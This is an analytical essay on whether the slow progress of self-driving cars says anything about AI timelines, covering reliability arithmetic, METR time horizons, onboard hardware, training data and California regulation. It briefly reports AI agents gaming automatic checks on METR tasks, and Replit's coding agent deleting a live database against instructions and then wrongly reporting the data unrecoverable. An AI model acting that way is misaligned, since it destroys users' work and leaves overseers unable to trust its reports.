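| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine lets the system attempt a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

Checking can also make a system more reliable. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, in time to fix them, a system that gets 99% of steps right performs like one that gets 99.9% right. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. A second review cuts errors tenfold again only if it catches nine in ten of those the first one missed. It may not if both checks share a blind spot. For example, an agent that has misread its instructions may well write tests that contain the same misreading.

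Human drivers set a high standard. In the benchmark that Waymo uses, they have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A typical American would take about 20 years to drive that far. Patel said in the interview that human drivers make a mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, but an ordinary driver would take about 30 years to drive 400,000 miles.

A driver who makes one decision a second and averages 15 miles an hour makes more than 60 million decisions between injury crashes. People make mistakes more often than that, but they drift out of their lane and steer back, or another driver brakes in time. So even in driving, many errors get corrected before they hurt anyone, but the correction has to come within seconds.

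### Is driving a special case?

Christiano argued in 2023 that people who expect reliability to hold back AI everywhere are relying too heavily on one example. In his view, driving depends on vigilance more than most human jobs do, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. A driver also makes a long series of snap judgements with no chance to review them, while a software engineer can think about the code and test it. Christiano added that in many jobs the exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers. A scientist, for example, can have nine bad ideas and still have a good year if the tenth one works.

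Karpathy disagrees about software that people depend on. An error in the code behind a live service can open a security hole and expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car crash can kill, but he described the potential damage from bad software as "almost unbounded". He accepts that mistakes matter little in "vibe coding", where someone has an AI write a casual program without studying the code.

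Patel pointed out that a coding agent held to the human driver's standard would have to work for seven years without a serious mistake. Because agents write code so quickly, they would do seven years' worth of work in much less time. Karpathy thought software was in some ways the harder problem, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do and general software engineering is much broader.

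Karpathy and Christiano are partly talking about different software. Karpathy is right that some code can do as much damage as a car, but the damage usually comes later. A programmer who writes a security hole on Monday may have until the release on Friday to find it, and a company can release the program to a few users first. Human programmers also write security holes, and they can work on critical systems because of these precautions. Christiano's argument is weaker for errors that get past the tests, because an attacker needs only one such error.

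In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan separates tasks where errors do little harm from tasks where they do a lot. This distinction is more useful than the one between driving and software. He has found "deep research" tools, which search the web and write a report, more useful than agents that shop online. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has spent real money. His group is trying to measure reliability separately from capability, because ordinary benchmarks tend to miss what researchers call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably enough to be trusted with it.

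Cotra asked whether a small team could already build a reliable shopping agent if it could be slow and expensive and check everything three times. Narayanan said that such an agent would be very convincing evidence against his view, since he expects costs to fall quickly. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Repeated checks would help only if the later ones found errors that the first one missed. Narayanan also thinks that agents will often have to learn to handle rare cases in real organisations, which takes time.

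### How reliable are AI agents?

METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Its headline figure is for a 50% success rate, and the figure it publishes for 80% is much shorter.

| Models | 50% success | 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
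| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours | 8 |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the later figures come from a METR report summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ratio may not have grown. METR's range for the 12-hour estimate is 5 to 61 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at the two levels as very similar.

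If agents made errors at a constant rate, as in the simple arithmetic, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The real gap is wider because failures cluster in certain tasks. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

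A user who learns which third of the tasks the model does consistently can get much better than 50% reliability by giving it only those, much as Waymo does by choosing where to drive. But trying again won't help with the tasks that the model always fails.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Two rough extrapolations from the early 2026 figures show how uncertain the answer is. If the error rate were constant throughout a task, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would imply a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR instead fits a curve in which success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and extending such a curve through the 50% and 80% figures gives less than a minute.

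The same two models give estimates of how long each extra nine of reliability takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the error rate per hour of work is constant, a horizon ten times as long means about a tenth as many failures on any short task, so each nine would take 12 months. On the more gradual curve, each would take 18 months.

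In both models, therefore, each nine takes about the same time, as Karpathy says. Each would take less than the 20 to 30 months he remembers at Tesla, but more than a tenth of that. Nobody has measured whether the trend continues at very high reliability, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that AI could advance very quickly on METR's tests and still need several years to reach a driver's reliability on work that demands it.

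### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions and, usually, a result that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole.

Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI agents perform work in their own offices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running the models.

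Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be right, because an agent may complete some jobs that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam calculates that the benchmark trend implied that the best models of 1 September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, so the OpenAI figure was about 12 minutes.

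The 26.7 hours is an indirect estimate, though, which Naam derived by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon for public models early in the year was about 1.5 hours, only seven or eight times as long as 12 minutes. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. The gap between tests and office work is large, but it is probably smaller than a factor of 133.

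### Why an agent that often fails can be useful

Consider a task that would take a person *T* hours. An agent attempts it first and succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the agent has failed, the person does the whole task from scratch. On average, the person spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours, so using the agent saves time whenever

*c* < *pT*

An agent with OpenAI's 46% success rate would save time on a three-hour task if checking its work took less than 83 minutes. So a system that fails more than half the time can be worth paying for, although this calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and assumes that the check is reliable.

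A car with a safety driver never meets this condition. The safety driver has to watch the entire trip, so *c* equals *T*, and even a car that completes 99.9% of its trips saves no labour. The company gains almost nothing from better reliability until it can remove the driver. A coding agent can earn money at every stage of its development, and its developers can spend that money on the next improvement. This difference is the best reason to think that driving was a special case. Waymo solved the problem only by building a car that can request help, so that a remote worker attends to it for a few minutes instead of the whole trip.

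Large code rewrites show how much difference easy checking makes. Sumner's translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, took 11 days. Reading all 535,000 lines in that time would have taken more than 13 hours a day at one line per second, so careful reading can't have been the main safeguard. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub, where one engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work of rebuilding the software behind its Copilot agent. The project came to more than 800,000 lines, took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI use.

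A rewrite is unusually easy to check because engineers can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the outputs. A program that does something new has no older version to compare against, so these projects are weak evidence that an agent could be trusted to design a new program of the same size.

An agent can also pass an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the work. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. A team that relied on the automatic score would have accepted those results.

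Some work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert has to judge work like this, which may take nearly as long as doing it.

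### Where the comparison with driving holds

An agent with permission to act can also do damage before anyone checks its work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. The mistake would have been far more serious if the deletion had been irreversible.

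How closely a job resembles driving therefore depends on when somebody can catch a mistake and whether they can reverse it.

| Work | When somebody can catch a mistake | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Before anyone relies on it, using proof-checking software | Very slight |
| Rewriting a program that has thorough tests | Mostly before release | Slight |
| Writing a research report | When an attentive reader checks it | Moderate if people act on it unchecked |
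| Shopping or booking travel | Often after paying, though a refund may be possible | Moderate |
| Changing a live database or network | Often after the damage, though backups help | Close |
| Advising someone in a medical crisis | Often after the person has acted on the advice | Very close |

Most occupations include several of these kinds of work. A radiologist can recheck a scan that an AI has read, but a surgeon can't review an AI's cut before it happens. An engineer might let an agent write a new payment system but insist on approving its launch. AI can therefore take over much of a job long before it is reliable enough to do all of it alone.

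For forecasts of AGI, the most important case is AI research, because automating it could speed up everything else. Most of this research needs less reliability than driving, because when an experiment fails, it wastes time and computing power, but the researcher can run another. Checking the work could become a bottleneck, though. If an agent does a month's work overnight, its supervisor has to spend days reviewing it or accept it largely on trust. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Handing those decisions to agents would require them to be much more reliable, particularly because a bad choice of direction might not become obvious for months.

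Christiano's definition of transformative AI also covers experts whose mistakes can kill people within seconds, such as air traffic controllers. The slow progress of self-driving cars is a good reason to expect those jobs to be among the last that AI does unsupervised. It is a much weaker reason to expect a long delay for programmers and mathematicians, whose own first attempts are often wrong.

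## Were cars held back by limits that large AI models escape?

Cars were held back partly by limits that large AI models escape. The computer in a car can run only a fairly small model, and this seems to have held Tesla back for years. Self-driving cars also had to get much of their experience on real roads, and AI could face the same limit in any work that companies can't easily simulate.

### The computer in the car

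Language models improved partly because developers kept making them larger. Size is usually measured in parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. A car's model can't grow as freely because it has to run on a computer inside the car, which can't depend on a phone signal when a child runs into the road.

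Kokotajlo told Bouchard in 2023 that this was his main argument for thinking AGI might be easier than robotaxis. Bouchard asked why the cost of serving ChatGPT's subscribers didn't limit its models as much. Kokotajlo replied that people were willing to pay for GPT-4 even though it was far too big for any Tesla computer. A developer can also train a bigger language model and hope that later revenue covers the cost, whereas to use a bigger model Tesla would have to replace the computers in cars it had already sold.

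A commenter on Christiano's post about his lost bets worked out how much a bigger computer would reduce a Tesla's range. At 30 miles an hour, the car's 55 kilowatt-hour battery lasts about ten hours. Over that time, the 36-watt chip would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or under 1% of the battery. Ten times as much hardware would use about 6%, and a hundred times as much about two-thirds. At 15 miles an hour, a more realistic average for a city taxi, covering the same distance takes twice as long, so these shares would roughly double.

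Electricity therefore allows one tenfold increase but not a second. The commenter suspected that the price of the chips mattered more. At a guessed $5,000 each, using ten instead of one would add $45,000 to the price of the car.

Few private buyers would pay that, but a robotaxi company might. Waymo's cars each cover about 70,000 miles a year, judging by the size of the fleet and its weekly mileage. At that mileage, $45,000 spread over four years comes to about 16 cents a mile. A human driver paid $20 an hour and averaging 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile.

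Bouchard's objection that Tesla could have filled the boot of a test car with graphics processors is therefore a good one, because a prototype doesn't have to be cheap. If one such car could have driven anywhere, investors would probably have paid to shrink the processors.

There are two partial answers. Extra processors help only if the company also trains a larger model to run on them, and Tesla had little reason to train one that its customers' cars couldn't run. Larger models also tend to take longer to respond, and a car has to react in a fraction of a second.

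Engineers can get around some of the size limit. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using "teacher-student" models, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The teacher can run in a data centre, and only the student has to fit in the car. The car then gets some of the benefit of a model too large to run on its own chip.

### Was the hardware a hundred times too small?

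Christiano gave a more precise version of the hardware argument in the 2023 exchange where he objected to double counting. He started from the assumptions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay that matching a human brain would probably take at least 10²⁰ operations a second, and that there was only a small chance that 10¹⁷ would be enough.

Driving uses many of the things that brains do well, including perception, prediction, planning and control. Christiano supposed that it takes a tenth of a brain. Even on the optimistic figure of 10¹⁷, a self-driving car would need

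10¹⁷ ÷ 10 = 10¹⁶ operations a second.

He thought that the cars of 2023 had about 10¹⁴, a hundred times too few. Anyone who accepted the essay's assumptions should have been shocked if such cars could be made to work, however much data they had. So he asked what Sanders could learn about AGI from their failure. A car with far too little computing power would fail whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

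Tesla's computers give a rough check on these numbers. *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives an estimate for the current computer, AI4, and says it is about five times as powerful as the previous one, HW3. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives a figure for the next chip, AI5.

| Hardware | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Tesla HW3 | just under 10¹⁴ |
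| Tesla AI4 (also called HW4) | 3 to 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tesla AI5, due for mass production in 2027 | 2 to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Christiano's figure for driving | 10¹⁶ |

Chipmakers count simpler operations than those used in most estimates of the brain, so the comparison is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Even so, Christiano's 10¹⁴ is close to the figure for HW3, the computer in millions of Teslas. In April 2026, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026). He had admitted this before and then backed away from it. Tesla's hardware, at least, seems to have been too weak.

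Sanders called Christiano's argument excellent but was reluctant to change the forecast. The cars of 2023 were still far worse than people at learning to drive, coping with crowded parking lots, reading unfamiliar signs, and driving in snow or on unmapped routes. Sanders thought these abilities might require many times more computing power.

To explain why, Sanders imagined training a person and an AI to drive from A to B until the AI was better at it. If both then had to drive from C to D, the person would do far better, because people can apply what they know about the world to a new route. Perhaps brittle driving takes 0.1% of a brain and robust driving takes 10%. Sanders added that 10¹⁴ operations a second would be much more impressive if a car needed only 100 miles of practice instead of millions of real miles and billions of simulated ones.

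This is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI must need little computing power because a car can get around San Francisco with so little. But it doesn't support the original argument that the slow arrival of self-driving cars counts against short AI timelines. If robust driving takes a tenth of a brain's computing power, nobody should have expected it from the computers of 2023, and its absence tells us little about what larger systems can do.

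Christiano's argument depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, which nobody knows. When Sanders applied the essay's method to driving, the plausible range ran from 10¹⁴ to 10²³ operations a second. If 10¹⁵ were enough to match a whole brain, the cars of 2023 would have had about enough computing power to drive, which would make their failure harder to explain. But data centres would then also have had enough hardware for AGI for years.

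Waymo's robotaxis show that a computer small enough for a car can drive well inside a service area, so hardware limits can't explain every delay. Hardware limits are a better explanation for why no car can drive everywhere and why Tesla is behind.

### Have larger models driven better?

Larger driving models have done better in simulation, and probably on the road, but no public figures separate the effect of size from everything else that changed. The most careful evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, in which Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, far more than in any earlier study of this kind, according to Waymo (2025).

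Each model received five seconds of movement by nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, along with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted the next 11 seconds, one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word. The models' errors fell predictably with more computing power for training, as happens with language models.

The study also estimated the best way to spend a given amount of training compute, *C*:

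best model size ∝ *C*^0.63

best amount of data ∝ *C*^0.44

To make the best model ten times larger, a company would therefore need about 39 times as much computing power and five times as much driving data.

The researchers then gave the models control of simulated cars for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, so the larger models drove better, but the improvement began to level off. The researchers suspected that this was mainly because of limited data and the simplified description of the scene, though it may be partly because traffic can't be predicted perfectly. Their experiments covered a little more than a hundredfold range of computing power, which they considered too narrow to establish a law for driving performance.

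One result weakens the argument about onboard hardware. For the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn about rare situations. They also suspect that driving takes less stored knowledge than language. If they are right, a shortage of driving data may have held cars back more than the limits of their onboard hardware.

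However, these models received a list of objects and positions that other software had already produced, and recognising those objects may need a much larger model. More onboard computing also helped in the study. Small models became competitive with larger ones when they generated more possible futures before making a prediction, although this stopped being worthwhile after a certain point.

Tesla has recently made its model much larger. According to BGR's *Elon Musk Claims Tesla's New Samsung AI Chip Will Be 40x Faster*, version 14.3 of its self-driving software had about a billion parameters. IT之家 reports that version 15, which reached its first customers on 21 November 2026, has about ten billion and runs on the same AI4 computer. In 2023, the commenter who worked out the effect on range said that Tesla couldn't simply add a factor of ten, "much less three". Tesla has now added one factor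 of ten, after moving to a computer with about five times the power.

Tesla says the new version needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, in which the human driver takes over because of a threat to safety. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) points out that Tesla didn't say what it was comparing against. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports an outside estimate of 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would imply about 2,000 miles before the update. The 50,000-mile estimate can't be compared directly with the 265,000 miles between injury crashes for human drivers, because many of these situations would have ended harmlessly without an intervention.

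The other evidence for version 15 is that robotaxis running an early form of it drove more than 380,000 miles without supervision and without a major accident. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fleet that drove no better than people could easily have had the same record. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, such a fleet would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have about a 24% chance of none. The chance of no major accidents would be higher, since they are rarer than injury crashes.

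Besides enlarging the model, Tesla gave it a new component for interpreting camera images, trained on millions of internet videos. Even if the 25-fold improvement is real, nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from the extra parameters.

It is also unclear how much hardware limits Tesla now. In TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip*, Musk says that AI4 is enough to make the cars much safer than human drivers, and that AI5 will go first to robots and data centres. Tesla even found room on AI4 for a display that generates live video of the surrounding streets, which uses half of one of the chip's accelerators. But Tesla also plans to double the computer's memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with ten billion parameters takes up 10 of the 16 gigabytes on an AI4 chip. A model ten times that size wouldn't fit even in the 64 gigabytes of the whole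 upgraded computer.

Companies have also begun to put vision-language models into cars. These general-purpose models learn from images and text together. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes a research model that adapts Google's Gemini to plan a car's path from camera images and navigation instructions. On public roads, Waymo uses such models in a smaller role, to give the driving system hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic. They are too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space.

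In 2023, one of Bouchard's readers asked why generative AI can't solve self-driving if it is so powerful. Part of the answer is that a large model might understand the officer's gesture but take too long to apply the brakes.

### Why cars need so much practice

Sanders said in 2023 that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than teenagers, despite billions of dollars of investment. A teenager might practise for 50 hours before taking a driving test, while Waymo's models in the scaling study learned from 447,000 hours of driving, about 9,000 times as much.

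The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent years learning how people and objects move. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of experience by age 16, and Waymo's data amounts to about five times that. People still learn far more efficiently, since hardly any of those hours had anything to do with driving, but the gap is much smaller than a factor of 9,000.

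Some kinds of practice are also more useful than others. Kokotajlo told Bouchard that the corrections Tesla owners make are a poor guide to danger, because nervous drivers intervene often, usually when nothing bad is about to happen. The most useful examples would show which of the car's own actions cause crashes, and Kokotajlo doubted that Tesla had even 100 of those.

Developers can get more data from other people's driving. Every trip by a Waymo car records the movements of many nearby vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on those movements, then tested whether the models could predict the Waymo car's. Training on ten miles of other vehicles' driving helped as much as training on two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. The observations all came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

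Self-driving systems can also learn in simulation. The simplest method is to replay a recorded journey, but then the other cars don't react to the self-driving car. If it brakes suddenly, the recorded car behind drives into it. In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic does react, so a model can learn from its mistakes without hurting anyone. Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles this way.

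Even so, the company says that nothing can replace driving on real roads with nobody in the car, because this reveals situations that simulators and human supervisors hide. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about AI forecasts, gives an example. When a group of Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot to wait for passengers, they began honking at one another in the middle of the night. An engineer can easily add this to a simulator afterwards, but probably wouldn't have thought of it in advance.

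### Does the real world set a speed limit on AI?

*Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took about three hours to become better than any human player in history. Waymo's technology goes back about 20 years, and its developers had to test each stage in slow field trials.

Narayanan believes that most useful AI will develop more like Waymo than like AlphaZero. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, partly because developers have to learn from how people use each generation of products to build the next. In conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes this as a speed limit that arises because developers have to wait for experience to accumulate and because people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

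If a new version of self-driving software drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such crashes is below about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive a new version about 300 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. At about 6 million miles a week, Waymo would need nearly a year to drive that far.

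Checking for injury crashes is much quicker. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, the company would need only about 800,000 miles without one, which its fleet drives in a day. Safety checks therefore take longest for small fleets and rare disasters, and they get faster as the fleet grows. AI software can often expand faster than a fleet of cars, because copying a program costs almost nothing, while each car has to be built.

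Cotra thinks AI might avoid much of the limit by transferring what it learns in one setting to another. An AI that had practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. Cotra also suspects current systems are unreliable because they are bad at noticing their own errors and at learning from a few examples. If AI matched humans at both, developers might no longer need to collect enormous amounts of data for each new job. An experienced driver who moves from Boston to London adapts to the other side of the road without driving another million miles.

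Narayanan agrees that reliability doesn't have to take a long time, though he expects it will. He says that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He thinks the best test would be for a company to develop a real-world ability, such as self-driving, entirely or mostly in a lab.

Driving has not passed that test as of December 2026. Waymo's simulated miles outnumber its driverless miles by a factor of at least 50, but it still relies on the real ones. Waymo has an interest in the view that real miles matter, because its record on real roads is its main advantage over competitors. Tesla's use of internet videos and Waymo's work with Gemini are early signs of the transfer Cotra has in mind, since both start from data that nobody collected for driving, but both companies then add a lot of driving data.

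How much self-driving cars can tell us about AGI timelines depends on where AI companies get their feedback. Cotra worries that they will focus on speeding up their own research, using simulated environments and their own offices, and turn to the outside world only once they have a system that learns as flexibly as a person. If so, the slow pace of learning on real roads would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Self-driving cars are a much better guide if such a system can't be built without years of experience in hospitals, courts and shops.

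## How much of the delay is law and business rather than capability?

Law and business explain much of why driverless cars are still rare, but not why no car can drive itself everywhere. California has twice taken a company's driverless cars off some or all of the state's roads, both times after the cars had made dangerous mistakes.

### Was driving solved years ago?

Some people who debate AI timelines online think Waymo essentially solved driving between 2021 and 2024, 14 to 17 years after the last DARPA contest. They say most roads still have no driverless cars because of regulation and companies' legal liability for harm their cars cause. If they are right, the third premise of the argument from self-driving cars is false, and the slow rollout since then is evidence about law and regulation rather than AI.

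An obvious objection to this view is that the cars have mostly avoided snow. One defender guessed that they work reasonably well in winter, but not well enough to protect the company from lawsuits. That is still mostly a point about reliability, because companies get sued when their cars hurt people. A car that is too great a legal risk in snow probably can't yet drive dependably there.

Liability would be an obstacle separate from capability if it kept cars off the road even when they were safer than human drivers. A jury might award more against Alphabet than against an ordinary driver, but by Waymo's own benchmark, people have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. Waymo's average injury crash would therefore have to cost more than 5.6 times as much as a human driver's before Waymo paid more per mile. Liability is more likely to deter the company from places where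 its cars have little track record, such as cities with heavy snow.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Cruise describes the second impact as unavoidable. The engineering firm Exponent also found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Carrier Management (2024).

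The worst failure came after the impact. Most of the woman's body was out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and the software failed to locate her. It also mistook the impact for a collision from the side. The car tried to pull over to the curb instead of making an emergency stop where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour. At that speed, 20 feet takes less than two seconds, too little time for a remote worker to step in.

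Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had dragged her, Fortune (2024) reports. On 24 October, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver. It chose to stop its driverless service in the rest of the country too.

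Nobody outside the DMV can tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had given an honest account. Waymo kept operating after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, although two federal agencies opened investigations. The crashes differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that Cruise lost its permits because it lacked candour.

The final decision was made by Cruise's owner, GM, which stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. According to Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), Cruise also had to pay a $500,000 fine over its account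 of the crash, an amount equal to only about four hours of its average losses.

GM's exit from robotaxis is poor evidence that the technology had stalled, because Waymo was expanding into more cities at the time (Transport Topics, *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*). GM was no longer willing to pay to catch up. But Cruise would have had less catching up to do if its cars had driven better, so this business decision was partly about capability.

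### The freeway ban

Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The first cluster of problems came the following spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

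Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after both sets of incidents. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down when it suspected one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two episodes the DMV singled out. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways on 11 November.

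Waymo's system failed in these incidents, but a regulator chose to respond with a ban. Another regulator might have waited, since none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering areas where people were working, even after earlier fixes. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

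Outside California, Waymo paused freeway rides by its own choice. Aguilar Prieto lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the five areas that had freeway rides, and the California DMV has no authority in those three. The company may have wanted to avoid similar bans elsewhere, but it also had not finished a fix.

Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and we would need to know how often to make a fair comparison. But unlike individual drivers, the cars in a fleet run the same software, which is why seven of them made much the same mistake on one day. That gives a regulator some reason to act sooner against a fleet than against a single bad driver.

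Waymo's other recalls also point to problems with capability. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Regulators are now asking whether Waymo's fix worked, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident in which an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit.

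Claims Journal also describes the collision behind Waymo's recall over hand signals, in which the car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. In the Cruise crash, too, the software failed to keep track of someone its sensors could no longer fully detect. Changing the law would not have fixed either problem.

### How much time do permits take?

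In California, legal delay can be separated fairly cleanly from technical delay because two agencies regulate driverless taxis. The DMV decides whether a company's driverless cars are safe enough for public roads. A company that wants to charge for rides then needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires insurance and a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, what happens if someone threatens a rider. Since the commission leaves driving safety to the DMV, better driving software would do little to shorten its review.

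California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four applications.

| Area | Waymo applied | Approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
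| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In the latest round, the DMV approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, but Waymo had to wait 266 days for permission to charge passengers. It spent 68 of those days preparing its application. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys and that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade. Commission staff ruled that these were policy arguments they had no power to consider, but asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and major disruptions.

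Even this delay may not have made much difference. Waymo opened San Diego to everyone on 14 October 2026, the same day as San Antonio and Tampa, where California's agencies have no say. A quicker permit might have let Waymo open San Diego earlier, but cities that didn't need one from California were not far ahead. Waymo has also run a public driverless service in Phoenix since 2020 without needing California's approval, and the service still took years to spread to other cities.

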